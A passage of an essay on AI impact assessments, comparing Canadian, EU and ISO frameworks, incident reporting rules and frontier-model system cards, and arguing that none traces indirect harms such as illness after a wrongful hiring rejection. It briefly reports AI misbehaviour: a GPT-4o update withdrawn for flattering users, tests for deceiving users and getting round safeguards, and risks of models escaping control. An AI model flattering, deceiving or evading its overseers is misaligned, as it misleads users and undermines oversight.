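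Effects on people have limited influence on the level. Software that scores half the available points in every area except impact has 58.5 points from those areas. Its total is then 35 percent (Level II) with no points for impact, and 65 percent (Level III) with the worst possible answers to all twenty impact questions. Impact questions are worth an average of 2.6 points each, so changing the answer on health alone would rarely change the level.

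Mitigation can lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15 percent from the risk score. For software with 95 risk points, the deduction would lower the score from 56 percent (Level III) to 48 percent (Level II). The consultation questions carry only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could earn the deduction without scoring on any of them.

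The rule for missing information is the biggest problem for counting indirect harm. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But it is incautious for risk questions, because a department that followed its rejected applicants and found some additional depression would get a higher risk score than one that never looked.

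The questionnaire is meant to decide how many safeguards a system needs, and it can do that without tracing every effect. The bookkeeper might have got an interview if a higher level had led a recruiter to read her application, and nobody would have needed to predict her depression. Departments must also repeat the assessment before launch and update it on a schedule. But the score that determines the safeguards depends on harms that officials already know about.

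### How officials fill in the forms

Departments must publish their assessments, so anyone can read their answers. One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning tool that helps sort work on employment insurance claims. The tool scored 30 points, about 18 percent of the current maximum, which placed it at Level I. At that level, the department did not have to get a peer review or notify claimants about the system.

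The department explained that officers would recalculate a claim if the client asked about it. That safeguard works only for people who ask, and claimants have less reason to ask if they don't know that software helped sort their files. In Indiana and in the Robodebt scheme, officials also relied on recipients to notice and correct mistakes, and many recipients didn't manage to. The Canadian tool may well be harmless, but a form that gave more weight to later effects would have included a question about what happens to claimants who never ask about their claims.

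*Getting the Future Right* (2020), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on interviews with about 100 people, mostly in public bodies and companies that used or planned to use AI. These organizations' checks before launch dealt mainly with technical performance and data protection, and rarely with other rights. This fits the suspicion that assessors concentrate on what they already measure. However, the report relies on what people said about their own work, and it came before the EU had any AI law.

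For a more direct test, two readers could independently record each published Canadian form's rating for health, whether the explanation mentions anything that happens after the decision, and whether it cites evidence. If nearly every department chose the lowest rating, the readers would still have to work out whether the systems were harmless or the officials didn't know, because both cases get the same score on the form.

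### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as *high-risk*, which brings extra duties for the companies that build and use it. One of these duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 27*, a deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system in its own processes
- how long and how often it will use it
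- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

A careful deployer could include everything that happened to the bookkeeper under the fourth item. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity, so depression is a relevant harm, and the affected groups could include applicants' children. But a deployer could also write "unfair rejection" and stop there. The article requires the deployer to say how long it will use the system, but doesn't require it to say how long the effects will last or to provide evidence about what happened to people after earlier decisions.

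Most private employers are exempt anyway, because the duty covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that screened nurses with the bookkeeper's software would have to assess it, but an accountancy firm would not. A bank would have to assess the AI it used for credit scoring, but not the AI it used for hiring.

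The accountancy firm might still have to do a *data protection impact assessment* under the EU's privacy law, which requires one where automated evaluation leads to decisions that significantly affect people. The assessment could in principle cover lost income and illness, but the firm would not have to publish it, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether it covered these harms.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the start of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses the Act lists as high-risk. National Law Review calls the delay the most significant change in the amending law.

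Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules for high-risk systems will apply to software already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of a program before the deadline can keep selling the same program afterwards under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The public hospital could therefore have until then to assess software it bought in 2027.

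In November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment and asked for comments by 15 January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It wrote the draft with help from the Agency for Fundamental Rights, and deployers will have to use the final version. Article 27 doesn't mention later effects, but since the draft follows the article's structure, that omission matters less than how the Commission words the question on risks. If the Commission added "What could this harm lead to, and for how long?", a deployer would need perhaps an hour to answer it.

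### ISO/IEC 42005 and the private employer

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is the only one of the three written for any organisation in any country. It explains how to identify and document the effects an AI system may have on individuals, groups and society, from the design stage onwards. It is broader than Article 27 because an organisation following it would also consider effects that don't infringe anyone's rights.

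It is also voluntary. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does require an impact assessment from companies that want their AI management certified, so a hiring vendor might do one to reassure its customers. The certificate would show that the vendor had a process for assessing impacts, but not that anyone had checked whether rejected applicants became ill.

The table compares how the three would treat the bookkeeper's case:

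| | Canada | EU Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind a private employer? | No | Only if it provides public services | No |
| When does it apply? | Now | From 2 December 2027 for new hiring systems | Now, for those who choose it |
| Lost job opportunity | Rated under economic interests | A likely entry under risks of harm | A likely entry |
| Later depression | One rating for health and well-being | Only if the deployer thinks of it | Only if the organisation thinks of it |
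| How long the harm lasts | A separate question | No question | Up to the organisation |
| Follow-up of rejected applicants | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### What counts as a "serious incident"

The AI Act also has a duty that begins after something has gone wrong. The *provider* of a high-risk system, which is the Act's term for its developer, must report any *serious incident* to the national authorities. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

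- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

"Indirectly" could mean almost anything, so the Commission explained it in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). An incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes include "secondary effects". The guidance gives four examples:

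- software misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on it and harms the patient
- software wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses an illness
- credit-scoring software wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses a loan
- recruitment software discards highly qualified people because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who passed

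In all four examples, the only step between the software and the harm is a person or organisation acting on the software's output. The loan and recruitment examples end with the refusal, which would be a direct harm in the sense used for the bookkeeper. None of the examples includes later effects of a lost job or loan, such as debt, eviction or illness. The Commission does not rule out such effects, and the term "secondary effects" is broad enough to cover them.

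The bookkeeper's depression could count as serious harm to health. The guidance includes a serious psychological disease if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. It is harder to show that the software probably caused the depression.

Take the invented example from the discussion of environmental law, in which a vendor's software wrongly rejects 100,000 people and 500 of them become depressed as a result. Suppose that a fault caused those rejections, and that 8 percent of the 100,000 would have become depressed that year anyway:

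Chance that the fault caused any one case = 500 ÷ (8,000 + 500) = about 6%

For any one of the 8,500 people, the fault probably made no difference. If authorities judged each case separately, the vendor would have nothing to report, even though its fault had made 500 people ill. But the definition does not require the provider to name the victim. If a good study showed 500 additional cases, it would be close to certain that the fault had seriously harmed at least one person. I think judging the cases together is the better reading, because the Commission wants reports to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. The Commission could settle the matter by adding an example to the final guidance.

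The vendor might instead have to report the fault as a breach of fundamental rights. The draft treats such breaches as serious incidents only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. An authority could therefore learn about discriminatory software without anyone tracing its effects on health. Software that wrongly rejected people at random would do similar damage to their health, but it would probably not count as a breach of rights under the draft.

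Some harms would not have to be reported because the systems that cause them work as intended. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as well as the provider stated. Misclassifications and sudden drops in accuracy qualify. If an employer sets a cut-off that excludes everyone with an employment gap, and the software applies it perfectly, there may be no incident to report. Robodebt's software also worked as officials designed it. Its averaging rule may have been too simple to count as AI under the Act, but a learned system carrying out an equally bad policy would raise the same problem.

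The deadlines also start only when someone finds out about the incident. A provider has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 if someone has died. A deployer that identifies one should tell the provider within 24 hours. These deadlines suit a misread scan, because the hospital will probably see the patient again, but the employer won't see the bookkeeper again and has no reason to learn that she is depressed.

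Hiring vendors may not have to report anything yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting rule, which applies only to high-risk systems. The July amendment postponed the section that defines those systems, but not the reporting rule itself. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendment. Makers of the largest general-purpose models report serious incidents under separate rules.

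### An impact is something assessors construct

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that better questions might not be enough if the forms measure the wrong thing. They compare proposals for AI assessments with older impact assessments, such as environmental ones, and distinguish a harm, which people experience, from an *impact*, which assessors construct so that an institution can measure the harm and act on it.

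Airport noise is a simple illustration. Residents lie awake, and their children struggle to concentrate at school, while an assessor records average decibels over 24 hours. The average measures something real, but treating it as the impact reveals some harms and hides others. Ten very loud flights at night could produce a lower average than constant daytime noise and wake many more people.

Hiring assessors use the impact ratio, which compares how often software passes applicants from different groups. An employer can calculate it from records it already has, and a regulator can set a threshold for it. But the ratio doesn't measure how rejection affects applicants, such as another three months without pay. Two systems could both have a ratio of 0.9 even if one spread its rejections widely and the other kept rejecting the same people.

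Metcalf and colleagues warn that companies may define impacts in ways that suit their own organisations but are too distant from the harms people suffer. They recommend defining impacts as close to those harms as possible, with the involvement of affected communities and several kinds of experts. They also consider who has the power to demand changes after an assessment. If a department answered the Canadian form's health question correctly but nobody could make it act, applicants would be no better off.

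One reply is that every measurement is a construct. Researchers measure depression with questionnaires, for example, and the cut-off between "depressed" and "not depressed" is partly a convention. Metcalf and colleagues could accept this, because their complaint is about how far a measurement is from the harm itself, and a depression score is much closer to what the bookkeeper suffered than an impact ratio is.

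The more serious difficulty is that closer measures usually take more time and money and make causes harder to separate. An employer can calculate its impact ratio in an afternoon and knows that its own selection process produced it. Measuring depression among applicants would take a year, and the result would also reflect their housing, their marriages and the economy. A distant measure can still be useful if it correlates with the harm. Researchers could check this once by measuring both at a few large employers. If employers whose ratios improved also kept fewer people out of work, others could use the ratio with more confidence. If there was no connection, a health department could learn very little from a good ratio.

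### Checklists and tests of foresight

Many assessors use a taxonomy of harms as a checklist, and ISO/IEC 42005 includes such a taxonomy. A checklist can remind a software engineer to consider financial loss and damage to health, but an assessor can tick both boxes without asking whether one harm leads to the other.

An assessor could instead ask which other harms each ticked harm might cause. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues has nine types of harm, which gives 9 × 8 = 72 possible links from one type to another. An assessor wouldn't research all of them, but might rule out the implausible ones in a morning. The remaining links would form a rough pathway diagram like those health impact assessors draw.

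*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) tried to help people think of more harms by asking online crowd workers what effects they expected from algorithmic tools that governments use. Their answers covered a wide range of effects and areas of life. Participants with no special training connected a tool for evaluating staff to effects on families, which is a cross-domain harm. A bad score could, for instance, keep an employee from being promoted and put a strain on the household.

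The study shows that a crowd can suggest such links. It did not track which of the effects occurred, and crowd workers may differ from the people a tool will affect. In *ECHO*, participants who were asked about hiring software mostly named lost opportunities, so the answers may depend heavily on how researchers put the question.

*AHA!* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) used a more structured method, in which a program combines the people a proposed use of AI could affect with the ways it could go wrong. The program turns each combination into an unfinished short story, and crowd workers and a language model fill in the harm. For hiring, the story might describe a qualified applicant whom the software keeps rejecting, and the workers and the model would say what happens to her next. Asking what happens next is a sensible way to identify indirect harms.

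Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 harms for five proposed uses. The crowd and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone. The researchers then interviewed nine responsible AI professionals, who found harms and affected groups they didn't think they would have come up with themselves. The professionals disagreed about whether to use the program at the start of an assessment or as a later check, and some feared it would turn an ethical question into a technical one.

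The number of examples is a problem. Each use had more than 800 on average, many of which presumably overlapped, and an assessor with a month might be able to investigate ten. Nine interviews can show that professionals like a tool, but not that it improves their assessments.

Neither study measured whether the predictions were right. Researchers could test this with systems whose effects are now known. They could give people a pre-launch description of Indiana's welfare system and ask them to rank its ten most likely harms. They would then count how many of the documented effects, such as unpaid debts and bankruptcies, were on the list. Without a limit on length, the test would be too easy, since a list of 800 harms would probably include every documented effect along with hundreds that never happened.

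A language model would need a different test because its training data probably covers Indiana and Robodebt, so it could repeat the known outcomes and appear to predict them. Researchers would have to ask it about systems that are launching now and wait for the results.

### Who could trace the later effects

Employers can reasonably object that they lack the data and expertise to assess indirect harms. A recruitment manager can't look up rejected applicants' prescriptions, and probably shouldn't be able to. Few human resources departments employ anyone who could separate the effect of a rejection from the effect of an earlier illness.

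Privacy law supports part of this objection. The July amendment lets employers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in their software. They can't pass those data to anyone else, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An employer would therefore need another legal basis to follow applicants' health for years or to send their records to a researcher.

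The numbers support it too. Suppose again that a wrongful rejection raises the chance of depression within a year from 8 to 8.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need this many people in each group:

(2.8² × 2 × 0.0825 × 0.9175) ÷ 0.005² = about 47,000

A firm with two hundred applicants could follow all of them and learn nothing about depression. Requiring each employer to do its own study would waste a lot of money.

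An employer doesn't need data to write down that a lost job could lead to debt or depression, or to say which applicants have least to fall back on. It can use published research to estimate the likely size of the effect. Guides exist for people who have never done an assessment. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases. It is mainly for public authorities, but any organisation can use it. Such a guide can help an employer ask about later harms, but not predict how many people will become depressed.

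Vendors and public bodies should do the measuring. A vendor with hundreds of customers could find 47,000 rejected applicants. Article 27 already lets deployers rely on earlier assessments, including the provider's, in similar cases. If the vendor had a legal basis, it could give the scores and dates to a national statistics office, which could link them to earnings and medical records and publish only the totals. CBS linked comparable records for victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and neither the tax authority nor the families had to assemble the data.

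Vendors have little reason to volunteer for a study that might find that their product makes people ill. The Commission could encourage them to do so in its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale. It must publish this guidance, with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

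## Frontier-model evaluations: what developers measure before and after release

Many vendors of hiring software and similar tools build on a general-purpose model from a *frontier developer*, one of the few companies that make the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Critics are partly right that these developers test what a model can do and ignore what later happens to people. Developers do test how their models answer people in distress, and some have run large studies of their users' work and loneliness. But those studies mostly happen outside the decision to release a model, and few cover people who, like the bookkeeper, were affected by a model they never used.

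### What the system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September 2026. Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The table sorts the main tests in both cards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, coding, professional work | Hacking, answers to medical questions |
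| Behaviour | Harmful requests, political and demographic bias, honesty, staying within limits | Harmful requests, attempts to get round safeguards, deceiving users, obeying restrictions |
| Closest tests of effects on users | Replies to people who mention suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Replies about self-harm, and to teenagers who may rely on the chatbot emotionally |
| Closest tests of effects on third parties | A simulated political influence campaign, requests for help with surveillance | Requests for help with violence or fraud |

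Both companies released newer models in November. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) suggest that the main headings have changed little. In November 2025, Google's card for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, reported automated checks for unsafe replies and needless refusals. Google separately tested for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.

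The tests in the bottom two rows of the table assess what the model writes or does, and none of them follows a person afterwards. For its longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's aims and tactics. An older Claude model plays that user, and Anthropic grades whether the new model responds appropriately throughout. The new model responded appropriately in 60 percent of conversations without instructions from Anthropic's own app, and in 94 percent with them. Both figures have wide margins of error.

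Because of the test, Anthropic added an instruction to the product before launch that tells the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does. Companies that build their own counselling apps on the model don't get this instruction automatically, although Anthropic encourages them to add similar safeguards.

OpenAI also tests mental health conversations with simulated users, and in October it added a separate benchmark called MentalHealthBench, according to the contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These are useful tests, but an assessor who wanted to know how many people a model harms would need four numbers:

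Additional harm = users × share in a risky situation × share of those who get a bad answer × additional chance of harm from a bad answer

A system card provides something like the third number, but only for difficult cases. OpenAI builds many of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. An assessor therefore can't multiply a failure rate from the card by the number of users. Assessors have to study people to get the last number.

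The standard test of demographic bias has a similar limit. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless the story gives more detail. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 answered every question correctly when the detail was missing and 89.9 percent correctly when it was included. A good score on this test doesn't show which applicants would miss out on an interview if a recruiter asked the model to pick ten people from two hundred CVs, a task with no answer key.

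Anthropic's test of influence campaigns comes closest to measuring harm to people who aren't users. The model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, for instance to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. A version without safeguards scored within the range for the company's higher danger level, which covers campaigns that need less than 10 percent human oversight. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were also simulated, so the test doesn't show whether real voters would have stayed home.

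Anthropic's card also has a section on the emotions the model expresses in real use, but no equivalent section on the emotions users express.

Developers can test models with real people before release, and they already do so for biology. In Anthropic's November tests, as quoted by Mowshowitz, expert teams spent up to 16 hours on difficult biological problems with the model's help, and 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished without the model. These exercises measure what people can do with a model, but studying how people fare after using one would require more participants and much more time.

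Developers also do most of this testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68 percent of them. A few outside groups did much of the rest, some with funding from the companies whose models they were testing. A developer's priorities therefore largely determine which effects anyone looks for before release, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

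### Three layers, and seven subjects

Critics have said for several years that evaluators look mainly at the model. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating AI in three layers. In hiring, for example, the *capability* layer would cover whether a model gives identical CVs the same score. The *human interaction* layer would cover whether recruiters follow the scores without thinking. The *systemic impact* layer would cover what happens to the labour market when many firms use such tools. The bookkeeper's depression belongs in the third layer, but an evaluator would need the other two to explain it.

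In 2024, Rauh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations. Few covered images, sound or video, and several known risks had no tests. Most evaluations examined the model apart from the setting in which people would use it.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, provide the largest count so far. They read 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects:

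- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the results. Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

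Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a paper they found under bias had almost certainly evaluated bias. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. A report with full marks on two subjects and zeros on the other five would average 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86, above the developers' average. But few developers got full marks on any subject, so the search method can't explain the whole gap.

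Companies' reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although they had shown earlier that they could report them. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. The researchers interviewed only ten people, so we can't tell how common these views are.

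This study can't show whether developers ignore the later effects of their models. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as inequality and lost trust, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. They covered seven subjects, all of which a developer can examine before anyone uses the model. Two of them, pollution and the treatment of data workers, concern harm to outsiders, but that harm comes from building and running the model, not from decisions made with it. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned data workers.

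The study also scored how much developers disclosed, not the quality of their tests. If developers report this little about effects they could measure in-house, they probably report even less about effects that take a year to appear in someone else's records. This is an inference, and checking it would require rereading the same reports.

### Harms that the risk definitions leave out

Developers and regulators have to decide which risks are serious enough to delay a release or require special safeguards, and most of their definitions of such risks describe disasters.

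Suppose that 100 million adults use a chatbot, and that using it raises their risk of suicide by 1 percent (both figures are invented). At the rate used earlier for Australia, 15 suicides a year per 100,000 adults, we would expect 15,000 of them to die by suicide each year without the chatbot, and another 150 with it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

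The 150 deaths would not meet the severity criterion, at least in any one year. They would also be very hard to measure, because the total would vary by about 240 in either direction by chance alone. An additional 150 deaths wouldn't stand out even if researchers knew the expected number exactly. OpenAI could also argue that the harm can be remedied by changing the chatbot. The same version of the framework dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to OpenAI's other policies. The GPT-6.2 card reports on three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

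California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The chatbot in the example causes three times as many deaths as the threshold, but it falls outside the definition because each death is a separate incident and none involves any of these things. Robodebt would have fallen outside it for the same reasons if a frontier model had run it.

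The European Union's definition is wider. Under the AI Act, the *systemic risks* of general-purpose models include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code of practice published in July 2025, which many developers have signed, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public mental health and economic security. Under the code, a risk's potential to set off further harms is a sign that it may be systemic.

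A developer could therefore count slow harm to users' mental health as a systemic risk under the European code. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If people become dependent on a chatbot because it is friendly and always available, a much weaker model might have the same effect, so the developer could argue that the code doesn't cover this harm.

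Anthropic's system card and *Risk Report* (2026) both give most weight to catastrophic harm in their formal risk assessments. There is a reasonable case for this. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, nobody can undo it, so the developer has to discover that ability before releasing the model. A company has time to notice and correct a harm that builds up over months. A long list of possible social effects could also distract staff from the few tests that might prevent thousands of deaths.

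But the argument for waiting holds only if someone looks for slower harms after release. The definitions specify which tests developers should run before release, but developers can largely decide for themselves whether to keep looking afterwards.

### What developers have studied after release

Developers have done more of this research than the system cards show, much of it on what people use the products for. In early 2025 Anthropic used software to sort about four million conversations with Claude by work task, without staff reading them. In about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the associated tasks. Later that year, economists at OpenAI and Harvard studied a sample of about a million ChatGPT conversations and found that most use was unrelated to paid work.

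Evaluators of hiring software need a way to join a developer's records to outside data about people's lives without showing researchers any individual's file. The ChatGPT study also did this, linking the accounts of about 130,000 users to public information about their jobs in a secure system that released only totals for groups of at least 100 people. The link was limited, and it showed who uses ChatGPT at work but not what happens to them as a result.

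Research on employment examines more indirect effects. In March 2026, two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, compared occupations where people used AI heavily with others. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the exposed occupations since late 2022, but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people there. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, had reached a stronger conclusion in August 2025 using American payroll records. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, a distinction the study took from Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude.

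Neither study can rule out other reasons for weak hiring, such as technology-industry cuts that had little to do with AI. Both include people who may never have used a chatbot, such as a graduate who missed out on a first job because an employer decided not to advertise it. Because the studies measure whole occupations, they can't attribute a lost job to one company's model, much less to one version of it. The results are therefore useful to a finance ministry but give a developer little help in deciding whether to release its next model.

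Studies of mental health draw more directly on how people use the products. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9 percent of a large sample of Claude conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship. People's language tended to become slightly more positive by the end of these conversations. This might be because Claude helped or because people generally end conversations politely, and Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether anyone felt better the next day.

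In an experiment, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The differences between these groups were mostly small. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end.

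The last result attracted the most attention and is the weakest evidence of causation. The researchers assigned the voice and the subject, but people chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the experiment also used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without it. A comparison group asked to spend the same time on something else would have helped answer that.

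In October 2025 OpenAI published the second number in the formula above, at least for one risk. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or 1.2 million of the about 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure shows how many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their crises, since people in distress may turn to it because it is free and available at any hour.

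Estimates of harm still depend heavily on the missing number. Suppose ChatGPT gives a bad answer to 1 percent of those 1.2 million people, or 12,000 a week. If one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened, there are about 620 additional attempts a year. If it is one in 100,000, there are about six. A developer that halved its rate of bad answers would not know whether it had prevented about three attempts a year or about 300. Good answers might also prevent some attempts, and the same research would have to count those.

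### Government trials

Governments have started to test, on a small scale, what happens when people use AI. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, launched a programme called ARIA that combines tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and *field testing*, in which people use an application roughly as they normally would. The pilot applications helped with harmless tasks such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the ending. Such applications are sensible for working out a method, but testing them can't reveal much about indirect harm, because their failures have few consequences.

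In a 2025 trial by Britain's AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Some discussed a real problem with their health, career or relationships, and others had a casual conversation. About three-quarters of the first group later said they had followed the chatbot's advice. An automated check of the transcripts found that the advice was rarely unsafe. Two to three weeks after the conversations, the well-being of people who had received advice was no better or worse than that of people who had chatted casually.

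A grader who read only the transcripts would have learned that the advice was safe, but not whether it helped. As in the ChatGPT experiment, everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without one. It also relied on participants' own accounts of what they did, and three weeks is too short to find out whether someone who changed careers regretted it. Still, a developer could run a similar trial in about a month.

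The harder problem is how quickly models change. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September 2026 and its successor about ten weeks later, and OpenAI's releases were similarly close together. By the end of a year-long study of one model's users, several newer versions would have replaced that model. Researchers could instead study features that last from one version to the next, such as memory of earlier conversations, or follow a product's users through each change of model.

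### Can a developer know how people will use its model?

Developers have good reason to concentrate on the model. The same model might score CVs for an employer, summarize case files for a welfare office and help a teenager with homework. The employer, not the developer, chooses the cut-off score and decides whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. Reuel and colleagues accept this reasoning and say that evaluating a particular use takes knowledge developers often lack. Deployers have their own duties to assess how they use AI, and a developer that tried to predict every use before release would have to guess at a very long list of them.

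This argument is strong when applied to what a developer can know before release, but much weaker afterwards, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers is often the only party that can see how people use it across many deployments. If two hundred employers use tools that send CVs to the same model, only the developer could find that the model gives unusually low scores at every employer to people returning from illness.

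Developers already look for patterns of this kind when they think the danger is serious. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines signs of risk from separate conversations, because a person's intentions may not be clear from any one message. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work to forecast how often Astra would misbehave. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as the previous model. A company could replay past hiring tasks in the same way, if the employers agreed, to find out which applicants a new model would score differently.

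The reply has limits too. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Some business customers have contracts that stop the developer from keeping their data, often for good reasons. Job applicants, for example, might not want an AI company to keep a file on every job they fail to get. Even a developer with every score would not know who was hired, who became ill or who lost their home.

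For its own users, a developer could find out more by asking them. Companies often release a new version to some users before others, and if they choose those users at random, they can compare the two groups. Suppose that 20 percent of users say they are often lonely and a new version raises this to 20.5 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the company would need this many answers from each group:

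(2.8² × 2 × 0.2025 × 0.7975) ÷ 0.005² = about 101,000

A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that, though almost no university could. Many people would ignore the survey, and those who were struggling might be the least likely to answer. The company would also need people's consent and a rule about what it would do if the new version made them lonelier, because otherwise the survey, like other studies, would have no bearing on release.

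### What counts towards a release

The table sorts the effects by how much they seem to influence whether and how a developer releases a model.

| Effect | What developers do | Part in release |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons or serious hacking | Test before release | Thresholds determine safeguards and who gets access |
| Covert political influence | Test on simulated people | Anthropic has a threshold, but the latest result was inconclusive |
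| Bad replies to people in crisis | Test before release | Leads to changes in instructions and training |
| Loneliness and dependence over weeks | Study some users after release | No published threshold |
| Fewer jobs in some occupations | Study whole occupations after release | None apparent |
| Illness or debt after someone else uses a model to make a decision | No measurement in the September cards | None apparent |

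Even the effects in the top row don't automatically trigger a decision. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in November that its new model fell short of the higher threshold for biology, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell which score would have crossed it. A threshold for loneliness would have the same problem, since the company would still have to choose the number and judge the evidence. Publishing the number in advance would at least let outsiders check whether the company kept to it.

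Developers sometimes add an effect to their pre-release checks after it has caused concern in deployed models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The formal tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI later said that such problems could block future launches. In October 2025, when it published figures on users in crisis, it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Eleven months later, it reported results on emotional reliance among users under 18 in the Astra card.

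In both cases the evidence was in the conversations, and the people affected were customers who could complain. A rejected job applicant has no account with the developer and may not know that a model read her CV, or which one. Developers are unlikely to find this kind of harm by studying their own users. They would need data from the employer, or from a statistics office that could link the employer's decisions to what happened to applicants afterward.

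## A worked count for one hiring system

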